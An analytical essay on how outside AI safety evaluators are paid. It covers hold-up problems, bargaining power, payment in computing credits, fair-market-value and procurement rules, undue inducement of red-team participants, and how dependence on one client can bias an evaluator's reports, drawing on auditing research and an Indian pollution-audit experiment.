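Some evaluations require tools with little use elsewhere. An evaluator might build tests around one developer's internal software, or train its staff to read that developer's records. The developer can then press for a lower fee, because the evaluator cannot recover its investment from another customer. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In Hart's main example, a power plant moves next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The parties cannot foresee every impurity that might matter. Years later the plant needs coal with less ash, and the mine can demand a high price for it because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. The plant became vulnerable by choosing a location that made sense only with this one supplier. An evaluator that builds its tools for one developer takes the same kind of risk, but as the seller.

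Suppose the evaluator needs $200,000 of software that works only with this developer's systems, and that running the tests costs another $300,000. If the two sides agree on a fee before the evaluator writes the software, it will accept no less than $500,000, and the price is $600,000. If it writes the software first, it has spent that money whether or not there is a deal, so it will accept as little as $300,000. The price is then $450,000, and the evaluator loses $50,000 on the project. An evaluator that foresees this will not write the software, even though the developer values the evaluation at $400,000 more than its full cost.

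The same thing can happen when a contract comes up for renewal. In his Nobel prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) argued that a contract may begin with many bidders and turn into an exchange between very few parties, because specialised investments set the winner apart from its rivals. These investments include skills people learn on the job.

Developers can also become dependent on evaluators. If a developer replaces an evaluator that knows its systems, it has to pay somebody else to learn them, and with a launch in three weeks it may not have the time. The side that is harder to replace has the advantage at renewal. Evaluators will probably be the weaker side more often, because developers usually have their own testers they can use instead. There is little evidence from renewals, though. When the British government extended Pattern Labs' first contract,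 it seems to have kept the original rate, which gives no sign that either side exploited the other.

The simplest protection against hold-up is for the developer to pay for the specialised tools in advance. Hart notes that hold-up need not discourage an investment if the contract can cover the investment itself. This works for software, because both sides can describe it and estimate its cost, but less well for the effort staff put into understanding a company. Williamson notes that longer contracts can also help if both sides make credible commitments.

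Economists' more drastic remedy is a merger, in which the power plant buys the mine. But an evaluator owned by the developer is no longer a third party. The evaluator can instead build general tests that work on any company's models, much as Hart's power plant might choose a site between several mines. It then depends less on one customer, but its tests may miss dangers that arise only in a particular developer's systems. Fear of hold-up can therefore make evaluations less thorough even if no developer goes back on a deal.

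### Payment in access and computing

OpenAI pays its outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing and does not tie payment to favourable results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the company's policy. Early access to models can also be valuable in itself. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next models before release.

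Free credits are often cheap for a developer to provide. Suppose a developer offers credits with a list price of $200,000, which the evaluator can use for its own research. The credits are worth $160,000 to the evaluator, and the computing costs the developer $40,000. With the usual minimum of $300,000, a maximum of $900,000 and a bargaining share of 0.25, the cash fee falls from $450,000 to $320,000. Both sides gain because the credits are worth more to the evaluator than they cost the developer.

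The evaluation's cost is then difficult to state. The cash fee is $320,000, but the developer's total cost is $360,000. The package the evaluator receives is worth $480,000 to it and $520,000 at list prices. Anyone comparing this evaluation with one a government bought for cash could reach quite different conclusions depending on which figure they use.

Credits that an evaluator uses up in the evaluation cover an expense but leave the evaluator with nothing to keep. The $400,000 of OpenAI credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation seem to be mostly of this kind. Access to an unreleased model is partly a requirement for the work and partly a reward, because the evaluator may also gain publications, expertise and a reputation that attracts donors. An evaluator may therefore be willing to work for no fee.

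An evaluator may accept less money in return for more freedom to publish its findings. OpenAI has disclosed some of the confidentiality and publication terms it agrees with outside testers.

### When evaluators have the advantage

An evaluator can charge much more once another developer wants its time. Suppose a second developer offers $800,000 for the same weeks. Because the evaluator could take that offer instead, its minimum is now $800,000, and the first developer has to pay $825,000, even if the evaluator's bargaining share is still only 0.25.

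This is most likely when several developers need the same specialists at once, for example to meet a shared deadline like the one under the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues judge that outside organisations could not immediately meet demand if every leading developer wanted an audit at the highest levels of assurance, though they could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels. Shortages should therefore raise the price of the most demanding audits first, while routine tests that many firms can run may stay cheap.

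The developer also has to need the evaluation. While outside testing is voluntary, a developer quoted $825,000 can rely on its own staff or release the model without an outside report. It can also refuse access to an evaluator whose terms it dislikes. Scarcity helps evaluators most when a law, an insurer or an important customer requires an outside evaluation and the developer cannot easily find another suitable evaluator.

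Higher fees will not produce many more evaluations straight away, because new evaluators need training. Suppose the evaluators in the monopsony example could carry out at most eight evaluations this year at any price. Competing buyers would bid the price up to $420,000, compared with the single buyer's $260,000, and would still get only eight. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking evaluators for more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners. An overbooked evaluator could do each evaluation less carefully, and its customers might not notice.

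## What would a fair price be, and do fair-value rules apply?

Bargaining theory predicts the price a developer and an evaluator will agree on, but it doesn't establish whether that price is fair. If the evaluator would accept at least $300,000 and the developer would pay up to $900,000, both gain from any price in between, so choosing a fair one requires another standard. American health-care law uses a standard called fair market value, and governments that buy from a sole supplier have their own tests. Nobody wrote these rules for AI evaluations, and most are meant to stop a buyer from paying too much.

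### Fair market value in health care

Suppose a hospital pays a doctor $200,000 a year for advice that takes two hours a month. The doctor also refers patients to the hospital, and Medicare, a federal insurance programme, pays for their treatment. The fee may really be a payment for the referrals. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay for such referrals. The physician self-referral law, known as the Stark law, limits when doctors can refer Medicare patients to organisations with which they have financial ties.

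Hospitals still need to pay doctors for real work. The Anti-Kickback regulations therefore contain "safe harbours", sets of conditions under which a payment does not count as a kickback. The one for personal services, in title 42, section 1001.952(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a written agreement that covers all the services involved and lasts at least a year. The parties must fix the method of calculating pay in advance, and the pay must be consistent with fair market value. It must not reflect the volume or value of business the parties send each other that federal health programmes pay for. The parties also may not contract for more work than their business purpose reasonably requires, so a hospital cannot qualify by paying a normal rate for unnecessary hours.

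The Stark rules define the price test more closely, in section 411.351 of the same title. Bricker Graydon's *The Stark Law Definitions* reproduces the text, which defines fair market value as the value in an arm's-length transaction, consistent with "general market value". For services, general market value is the pay that well-informed parties would agree on through genuine bargaining if they were "not otherwise in a position to generate business for each other". Hinshaw's *New Stark Regulations Further Clarify Definitions of Fair Market Value* reports that the regulator declined to name conditions under which pay automatically passes. A hospital therefore has to be able to defend its own valuation.

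### Why some prices make poor comparisons

The clause about other business is important because a price can include payment for something else. Suppose an evaluation would normally cost $400,000. A consulting firm that also earns money helping clients use the developer's models charges only $300,000 to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer pays another evaluator $550,000, hoping for a gentle report. The average is $425,000, which is close to the normal price only because two unrelated distortions nearly cancel out.

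Accenture does evaluation work for Anthropic, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Even if their evaluation fee were public and honestly set, it would be a doubtful guide to what the evaluation alone is worth. Smaller evaluators' fees may also reflect other interests, such as access to the developer's next model or the hope of more work. A strict valuer might therefore have to exclude almost every fee that a developer has paid.

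The definition also does not address bargaining power. In the earlier monopsony example, competing buyers paid $340,000 for each evaluation and a single buyer paid $260,000. Either price could come from genuine bargaining between well-informed parties with no other business between them. The law firm Taft notes that, according to the regulator, fair market value concerns hypothetical parties. But the definition leaves open whether the hypothetical evaluator has several developers to choose from or only one, so it does not settle the disputed $80,000 difference.

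### Do these rules reach AI developers?

Neither rule covers a developer's payment for an ordinary safety evaluation. The Stark definitions apply only to the self-referral law. The safe harbour is an exception to the Anti-Kickback Statute, a criminal law about federal health-care business, and a test of a model's hacking ability involves no such business. The statute might well apply, however, if a company paid a hospital to evaluate a diagnostic model and the hospital also ordered the company's products at Medicare's expense.

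Developers and evaluators could still copy the conditions into their contracts, and the procedural ones would probably be more useful than the price test. A fee method fixed in advance rules out a bonus after a clean result. A full list of services would reveal any side work. A minimum term would make it harder for a developer to cut the fee straight after an unwelcome report. A year is too long for a six-week test, but the parties could sign a one-year agreement that covers several tests.

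### What public buyers must do

American agencies must establish that a price is "fair and reasonable" before they sign a negotiated contract. The rules are in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. Virtually all agencies already use the new text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council that maintains the regulation proposed a permanent version of Part 15 on 18 September 2026, with comments open until 19 October, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026).

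The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, gives officials an order in which to look for evidence of a fair price (section 15.403-1), but no formula for one. If suppliers compete, the bids are usually enough. Otherwise officials look at past prices, starting with those the government already has on file, and ask about the supplier's costs only as far as they need to.

A purchase normally counts as competitive if there are two independent bids, which NIST received for the Analygence order. A civilian agency such as NIST may also treat a single bid as competitive if the bidder believed it had a capable rival and a more senior official approves.

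A stricter rule applies to large contracts awarded without competition. The supplier must certify that its cost and pricing data were accurate, complete and current when the two sides agreed the price. If faulty data raised the price significantly, the government can recover the difference with interest. If the supplier knew the data were faulty, the government can also add a penalty equal to the overpayment.

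Congress raised the threshold for certification from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect*, 2026). Section 15.403-3 of the new text, formerly 15.403-4, still shows the lower figure. National Law Review applies the increase to civilian and military purchases alike, while Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* presents it as a change for defence contracts. The increase has hardly mattered for AI evaluations so far, since the Analygence order could reach at most $2,095,338, which is under both thresholds.

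A supplier of a commercial service does not have to certify its costs. This exception can also cover services that are only "of a type" that firms sell competitively in large quantities, if the supplier gives officials enough information to judge the price. Testing a company's network for weaknesses would easily qualify because many firms sell that service, but testing a model for classified weapons knowledge probably would not. Evaluations of unreleased models fall in between. Because developers keep the fees for these evaluations secret, an official might still have to ask about labour and overhead costs.

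The British Ministry of Defence uses an explicit formula when it buys without competition:

price = allowable costs × (1 + profit rate)

The Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO) oversees this system, aiming for good value for the state and a fair and reasonable price for contractors. The profit rate starts from a baseline, which is then adjusted to suit the contract. To calculate the baseline, the SSRO finds the median profit, as a percentage of cost, among companies that do comparable kinds of work for each of the last three years, then averages the three medians, according to its *QandA Briefing* (2026). The baseline is 9.10% for contracts signed from 1 April 2026, up from 8.56% the year before, according to SSRO's *2026/27 baseline profit rate (BPR), capital servicing rates* (2026).

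The formula is attractive in a single-buyer market because its baseline comes from other companies' results, so a strong buyer cannot simply negotiate it down. However, it applies only to defence contracts. AISI belongs to the science department, so it did not have to use the formula when it hired Pattern Labs or SaferAI without competition.

### One evaluation, three prices

Suppose a developer wants a six-week test of whether its unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks. Valuers generally work from comparable prices, cost or expected income. Under AHLA (2016), a guide to health-care transactions, any of the three can support a fair market value. For an evaluation like this one, the closest equivalent to expected income is the loss it may help the buyer avoid.

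The cost method adds up what the evaluator spends. In this illustration, four researchers each cost $7,500 a week, and overhead is 40% of labour.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Labour | $180,000 |
| Overhead, such as management and rent | $72,000 |
| Computing | $60,000 |
| Specialist inputs, such as details of unpublished software flaws | $48,000 |
| Total cost | $360,000 |
| Profit at 8% | $28,800 |
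| Price | $388,800 |

At the British baseline profit rate, the price would be $392,760. When an American agency reimburses a supplier's costs and adds a fixed fee, the law caps the fee at 10% of estimated cost, or 15% for research. The price would be $396,000 at the 10% cap and $414,000 at the 15% cap, so the choice of profit rate makes little difference.

The price depends heavily on the cost of labour. The Analygence order works out at about $161,000 per person per year for pay and overheads. At that rate, the four researchers would cost about $74,000 instead of $252,000, and the price would fall to about $197,000. The lower rate might reflect less senior staff or a buyer with strong bargaining power. If a single buyer has already held down an evaluator's wages, a formula based on the evaluator's costs will include those low wages in the "fair" price.

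The table also leaves out the cost of waiting. If the model arrives two weeks late and the researchers have nothing else to do, the evaluator loses $60,000, about twice its profit. Under the American rules, officials should allow more profit to a supplier that bears more cost risk, as it does under a fixed price. Setting profit as a percentage of cost rewards spending, since another $48,000 of specialist inputs would earn the evaluator a further $3,840. Setting the profit in dollars at the start, based on the estimated cost, removes most of that incentive.

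An estimate based on comparable prices is much lower. Pattern Labs' first contract with the British government came to about £105,000 a month and its second to about £51,000. At those rates, and an assumed $1.30 to the pound, six weeks would cost about $189,000 or $92,000. But the contracts covered different work, and the records do not show how many people did it. Under the American rules, an old price may be a poor basis for comparison if the terms differ or if it is uncertain that the price was reasonable. Pattern Labs was the only bidder for the first contract, so there were no competing bids to show that its price was reasonable.

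The third method values an evaluation by the developer's losses it could prevent. Suppose the outside test has a 2% chance of preventing a $100 million loss, which makes it worth $2 million. The developer's own staff would have a 1.1% chance at no extra cost, so the outside test adds $900,000 of value. This is the maximum price, since a developer that paid all of it would be no better off. The figure also depends on chances that nobody can estimate to within half a percentage point. If the outside team's chance is really 1.5%, the added value is only $400,000.

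The cost method is the best starting point of the three, mainly because an outsider could check it against the evaluator's accounts. Comparable prices will become more useful if developers publish what they pay.

### Ceilings and floors

Fair-value rules mainly limit overpayment, because a generous fee can disguise a bribe. That worry also applies to evaluations. If a developer paid $900,000 for $360,000 of work, people could reasonably ask what else it was buying, even if the payment was not an undue inducement.

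Health-care law can also prohibit prices that are too low, as when a hospital rents an office to a referring doctor for almost nothing, because the low rent rewards referrals. The law applies much less to a supplier that is paid a low price because it is in a weak position. Under the Stark rules, a deal can be commercially reasonable even if one side makes no profit.

A single buyer's power tends to push the price down, and a price ceiling on its own could push it down further. Suppose the evaluator will accept no less than its full cost of $360,000, the developer would pay up to $900,000, and the evaluator's bargaining share is again a quarter. They agree on $495,000. A rule that limited the price to cost plus 8% would reduce it to $388,800. The evaluator would lose $106,200 to the developer, which already had more bargaining power.

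A price floor matters when an evaluator will work for less than full cost. Suppose donors cover its overhead and a cloud company provides free computing, so it needs only $228,000 from the developer. If the developer values the evaluation at $500,000, the price is $296,000. A floor at full cost would raise the price by $64,000 to $360,000, and the developer would still gain $140,000. But if the developer valued the evaluation at only $300,000, the two would have agreed on $246,000 without a floor, and the floor would prevent the evaluation.

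The case for a price floor is stronger where the law requires an evaluation, because the developer cannot skip it. Where testing is voluntary, a floor would lead developers to drop some of the evaluations they value least, which may include some that matter a good deal to the public.

If no regulator sets prices for the whole market, buyers can still guard against low bids as American agencies do. *FAR Overhaul* tells civilian agencies to avoid, as far as practicable, taking the cheapest acceptable bid for audit, cybersecurity and other expert services. An agency can instead choose the best technical proposal and then check that its price is fair and reasonable. Officials can also run a "cost realism" analysis to check whether a bidder's estimated costs are realistic for the promised work. On a competitive fixed-price contract, they may use the result to judge the risk of poor performance,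 but not to change the bidder's price.

Developers could adopt the last of these checks, because a higher fee does not guarantee more careful testing. An evaluator could collect $388,800 and do only $200,000 worth of work. A buyer that has agreed on 24 researcher-weeks can at least check whether the evaluator worked them.

### How donations distort the figures

Gifts make an evaluation look cheaper than it is. The evaluator with free overhead and computing has only $228,000 of costs on its books. Adding 8% gives $246,240, which the next buyer may take for the going rate. A rival without donors would have to charge $388,800 for the same work, 58% more, and would look overpriced. METR is an extreme case because it takes no money from developers, so the cost of its work can't be inferred from what they pay.

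An evaluator can correct for this by valuing every input at its market price and listing the gifts on a separate line. Here the full cost is $360,000 and the gifts are worth $132,000, leaving the customer to pay $228,000. The evaluator and its donors can then decide who should benefit from the gifts. If the customer is a small charity, they may want to pass the saving on. A wealthy developer has a weaker claim to it, so the evaluator could charge it the full cost and spend the donors' money on tests that no developer will buy. The donors would have to agree, since otherwise the evaluator would collect twice for the same overhead. Epoch AI's policy of charging at least as much as industry consultants is a simpler way to avoid subsidising customers.

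Computing credits from the developer under test need different treatment. Suppose the $60,000 of computing consists of credits at list price, which cost the developer only $12,000 to provide. A "price" of $388,800 could then be $328,800 in cash plus the credits, which would cost the developer $340,800 in total. Since the test uses up the credits, it is sensible to leave them out of the evaluator's pay. The evaluator's other costs are $300,000, so with 8% profit the cash price is $324,000.

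## When is payment for an evaluation an undue inducement?

A payment can match fair market value and still do harm if it is so tempting that the recipient stops thinking about the risks. Specialists in research ethics call this undue inducement, or undue influence. They developed the idea for medical trials, where somebody short of money might accept a dangerous drug for the fee. Some people in AI evaluation are in a similar position, such as a student paid to spend an afternoon getting a chatbot to produce hateful text, though the position of a non-profit with lawyers and a contract to protect is rather different.

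### The rule in research on people

*The Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, set out the principles behind American rules for research on people. ACRP's *Paying Subjects to Take Part in Research* (2019) gives the report's definitions of two key terms, coercion and undue influence. Coercion is an overt threat of harm made to get someone to comply, while undue influence is an offer of an excessive or improper reward for the same purpose.

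The main American regulation, the Common Rule, allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence" (Code of Federal Regulations, title 45, section 46.116, 2019). It defines neither term, so an institutional review board, a committee that approves studies in advance, has to decide what the requirement means for each study.

HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance that paying participants is common and generally acceptable. It has deleted an earlier warning against paying so much that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It now accepts that pay may include compensation for risk and that wanting the money can be a good enough reason to take part. Its test is whether the money stops people from examining the risks.

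In 2019 an HHS advisory committee used two imaginary volunteers to show when payment is an undue influence. The first has studied the risks and is worried by them, but agrees because they need the money. The second is desperate and does not want to hear about the risks. The committee considered only the second unduly influenced, and preferred to help such volunteers with a waiting period or a test of understanding rather than cut everyone's pay.

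The committee also sorted payments by purpose. Reimbursing expenses, compensating people for their time and giving small tokens of thanks raise no concern, because they don't make a study much more attractive than other ways of spending the time. An incentive on top of these might raise concern. FDA's *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018) adds that a board may not count payment as a benefit when it weighs a study's risks, so a sponsor cannot justify excessive risks by paying more.

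### Neighbouring problems

Several other things can be wrong with a payment, and they call for different remedies.

| Problem | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undue inducement | An attractive offer stops someone from weighing a risk properly | A student accepts $5,000 to review disturbing material without reading what it contains |
| Coercion | Someone threatens to violate another's rights or break an obligation | A developer withholds a fee it already owes until the evaluator softens a report |
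| Exploitation | One side takes unfair advantage of the other's weak position | A company pays testers very little because they have no other work |
| Kickback | A payment secretly buys other business | A consulting firm gets a generous evaluation fee for recommending the developer's models to clients |
| Contingent fee | The payment depends on the result | An evaluator gets a bonus if the model passes |

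The HHS committee argues that a genuine offer of payment cannot coerce, because a person who declines it loses nothing they were owed. By that reasoning, a developer does not coerce an evaluator by refusing access to its next model, however much the evaluator wants it. But threatening to withdraw access the developer had already promised in a contract would be coercion.

Kickback law can cover payments that don't distort anyone's judgment. Goodwin's *Deadline Approaching* (2026) reports that the HHS inspector general treats even childcare costs for trial participants as potentially covered by the Anti-Kickback Statute. The advisory committee had considered these payments ethically harmless. In June 2026 the inspector general asked whether such payments need new safe harbours.

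### Does a good review remove the problem?

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks worries about undue inducement are mostly misplaced. According to Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, he defines an undue inducement as a very attractive offer that undermines a person's judgment and leads them to accept serious risks to their fundamental interests. He argues that if a review board has rejected every study with unreasonable risks, nobody who joins an approved study is making that mistake, however much it pays. The head of the US HHS office that oversees this research took a similar view in 2022, saying that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence, according to Bioethics Today's *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*.

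One reply is that boards approve a study for a whole population, and a trial that is reasonable for most people can still be a terrible choice for someone with an unusual health problem or two small children. The HHS committee therefore cares about how people decide, even when the study is acceptable.

*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* raises a different objection, that an incentive can be irresistible to people who do not want to take part. Their choice is then not really voluntary, even if they fully understand the risks. This objection seems too broad, since many people work night shifts they dislike because the pay is good, and we don't usually conclude that their employers have overpaid them.

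A more practical difficulty is that payment can make a study riskier than the board expected. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that volunteers may hide parts of their medical history or join several studies at once. Researchers can check some of this, but a board that relied on honest answers may have underestimated the risk.

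Emanuel's argument is also little reassurance when nobody has reviewed the work. A developer that hires contractors to attack its model is probably not doing research on the contractors, so it may not need a review board's approval.

### What happened when researchers varied the payment

The best evidence on payment comes from two experiments by Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*. They attached each experiment to a real medical trial, one on giving up smoking (654 eligible patients) and one on getting hospital patients to walk (642). They randomly assigned the patients to different payments and recorded how many agreed to take part.

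| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 21.8% agreed | 35.9% agreed ($200) | 47.1% agreed ($500) |
| Walking | 45.4% agreed | 48.1% agreed ($100) | 43.0% agreed ($300) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the other. To look for undue inducement, the researchers asked patients how risky the trial seemed. If money reduces patients' attention to risk, their view of the risk should have less effect on whether they enrol when the payment is larger. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence of this in either trial. Patients offered more money also spent about as long reading about the risks, and understood the trial about as well, as those offered less.

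Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, object that the result depends on a debatable threshold, which Halpern and colleagues set at an odds ratio of 2.0. Suppose 40% of paid patients enrol however risky the trial seems. Under this threshold, there is undue inducement if enrolment among unpaid patients falls from 40% to 25% when the trial seems risky, but not if it falls to 26%. Ngo and colleagues are right that no experiment can determine where to set the threshold. But a much stricter one would have given the same answer, because the upper confidence limits were only 1.15 for smoking and 0.99 for walking. In the same example, 1.15 corresponds to a fall from 40% to about 37%.

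A bigger limitation is that these trials were low-risk and offered participants no more than $500. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* did find the changes in behaviour that critics of large payments predict, but it concludes that they do not justify limits on payment. It recommends similar experiments in the field, though nobody seems to have run one on AI testers.

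### People who attack models or join trials

Red-teaming means attacking a model to expose harmful behaviour. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Organisers offered incentives ranging from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

Research ethics is relevant here because red-teaming can distress the people who do it. In a small study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans from less prestigious universities to make chatbots insult people like themselves. Distress rose by about one standard deviation over the 45-minute task. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, yet 14 of the 20 said the task was too short.

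The pay was probably not an undue inducement. Participants received $38 for a 120- to 150-minute session, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and they could stop at any time and keep the full amount. A review board had approved the study, and the researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. A much larger payment might have given those seven a reason to hide their symptoms.

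Bounties need more care. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers received base pay and could earn bounties for successful attacks, usually $510 for each combination of system and task. These bounties are contingent payments, but they reward finding faults, so they don't encourage a flattering result. The tasks tested which instructions a model follows, which is unlikely to upset anyone. A $510 bounty for extracting descriptions of child abuse would be much harder to defend, because it would pay people to continue after they wanted to stop.

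Other participants help to measure whether AI makes dangerous work easier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, some with AI help and some without. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and anyone who withdrew kept the pay for time already worked. The HHS committee accepts such bonuses, provided that participants also receive fair pay for their time as they go. The paper does not state the amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the bonus was large enough to keep people there against their better judgment.

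The form of payment can also affect the findings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) paid most participants in its written tasks by the hour, without performance incentives, so they had little reason to use AI when they were not supposed to. An evaluator may therefore have a good scientific reason to avoid bonuses even when they pose no ethical problem.

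### When the pay is too low

A single buyer is more likely to underpay red-teamers than to pay them so much that they overlook the risks. Suppose one company hires all the red-teamers who speak a particular language, and pays them $20 an hour when competing companies would pay $30. If a review board worried about undue inducement then caps pay at $15, the company saves another $5 an hour and the red-teamers are worse off.

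Low pay may not protect poor people. The HHS committee points out that they may still accept a small payment, and may be the only ones who do. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes a related practice, "ethics dumping", in which researchers keep costs down by moving studies to places where small payments look attractive. Larger payments can also broaden participation. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Halpern data and found that incentives were associated with smaller enrolment gaps between Black and White patients.

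Underpayment can also bias an evaluation. METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial of whether AI tools made them faster. It paid $50 an hour in a later study. METR (2026) reported that the later study was missing some of the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. METR attributes these gaps mainly to programmers' growing expectations of AI, but it also mentions the pay cut.

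*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* argues that its proposed limits on incentives would not exploit anyone, because they do not restrict reimbursement or compensation. This argument works if someone can determine what full compensation is. The going rate is a poor guide when a single buyer sets it. The average local wage, which the HHS committee mentions as a benchmark, is better because the buyer does not control it.

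### An evaluator's staff

Staff who test models face some of the same risks as outside participants. HHS warns that employees may agree to take part in their employer's research in the hope of a promotion. A junior tester may likewise feel unable to refuse a month of work with violent or sexual material. Evaluators could let staff decline such work without explaining why to the manager who sets their pay.

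Owning shares in a developer creates a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could influence a decision the researcher is supposed to make for others. Suppose a researcher owns $300,000 of shares in the company under test, and a bad report would reduce their value by 5%. Reporting the problem honestly would cost the researcher $15,000. The researcher may understand this perfectly well, and a softer report would serve their interests, so their judgment about their own welfare is not distorted as it would be by an undue inducement.

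The hope of a job at the developer has a similar effect, even without an offer. An offer of twice the salary during an evaluation looks more like an inducement, but a lenient report would still mostly put the public at risk, rather than the evaluator.

Evaluators can require staff to sell their shares in developers, or keep them off evaluations of companies where they own shares or are seeking work. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving an evaluator would have a bigger drawback. The field has only a few hundred specialists, and the ban might lead some of them to skip evaluation and go straight to a developer.

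### The evaluating organisation

An organisation can misjudge a risk to itself. A small evaluator might be so pleased with a $900,000 contract that it ignores the chance of a ruinous lawsuit or agrees to handle dangerous material without proper security. This is close to undue inducement, and the remedies used in medical research would help. The evaluator could get independent legal advice and wait a week before signing.

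Early access to a model could also be an undue inducement. HHS gives the example of a lecturer who offers students extra credit for joining a study. This is undue influence if the students have no other way to earn the credit, so the lecturer can solve the problem by offering another assignment for the same credit. An evaluator that wants to study a particular unreleased model has no such alternative, because only the developer can offer access. It may therefore accept a restriction on publishing that it would otherwise reject.

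Undue inducement is a poor fit when the worry is a lenient report. An evaluator that plays down a danger to keep a client may have judged its own interests correctly, and the harm falls on people who never agreed to the deal. Under Emanuel's test, the payment would not be an undue inducement, because the evaluator has not taken a serious risk with its own fundamental interests. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, come closer to describing the problem by treating undue influence as a kind of corruption. For evaluations, "conflict of interest" is the more useful term, since it applies even if nobody has yet done anything corrupt. METR uses the term in its own policy, which commits the organization to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

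The choice of term affects the remedy. A smaller fee might help if the problem were undue inducement. But an evaluator that charges a modest $388,800 may still depend on the client to survive, and cutting its fee would leave it with smaller reserves if it lost the contract.

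## Does dependence on one payer change what evaluators report?

An evaluator whose fee is fixed in advance, with no bonus for a clean result, can still lose money by reporting bad news, because the client may not hire it again. Research on auditing shows that such dependence can badly distort reports, though it does not always. There is good evidence that AI developers influence the conditions of evaluators' work, but much less evidence about whether this changes the findings.

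### The profit an auditor stands to lose

The standard theory comes from *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981). *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains it as follows. Auditing a company gets cheaper as the auditor learns how the company works. A rival would have to learn from scratch, so the existing auditor can charge more than its costs without losing the client. Auditors competing for a new client foresee these later profits and bid less than the first audit costs them, which accountants call low-balling.

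Suppose a developer wants six evaluations over several years. Each costs $400,000 to carry out, and a new evaluator must also spend $500,000 learning the developer's systems. After the first evaluation, a rival would need $2.5 million to do the other five, so the existing evaluator can charge $500,000 for each and make a total profit of $500,000 on them. Because evaluators expect that profit, they bid the price of the first evaluation down to $400,000, although it costs the winner $900,000. The winner then breaks even only if the developer hires it for all five remaining evaluations.

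Suppose the evaluator finds a serious problem and expects to lose the developer's business if it reports the problem in full. A softer report would protect $500,000 of future profit. If there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the softened report, and exposure would cost the evaluator $2 million in lost business, the expected cost of softening is only $200,000. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report. Full reporting would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 25% or the lost business were above $5 million.

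The evaluator's incentive to report honestly also depends on how likely the developer is to leave over an honest report. If that chance is only 30%, an honest report costs the evaluator $150,000 on average, less than the expected cost of a softened one.

In DeAngelo's model, an auditor's business with other clients acts as a "collateral bond" that the auditor forfeits if those clients find out it has cheated. In the example, an evaluator with $10 million of other business at risk would expect to lose $1 million by cheating, twice what it could gain. Larger auditors should therefore be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, similarly treats income from many clients as the main private incentive for good auditing.

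Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditing a company gets much cheaper with experience. They also find it unclear why having more to lose would make an auditor better at discovering problems, as opposed to reporting them. Furthermore, the bond works only if the other clients want an honest auditor. If they prefer a lenient one, a reputation for leniency brings in business.

### An experiment with polluting factories

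Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat seem to have wanted lenient auditors. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly environmental audits to the state regulator, and they choose and pay the auditors themselves. The rules include some safeguards. Auditors must be recertified every two years, cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

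Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the experiment to the new system.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
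| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None, except a research sample near the end | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

For the re-checks, staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and took the same measurements in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

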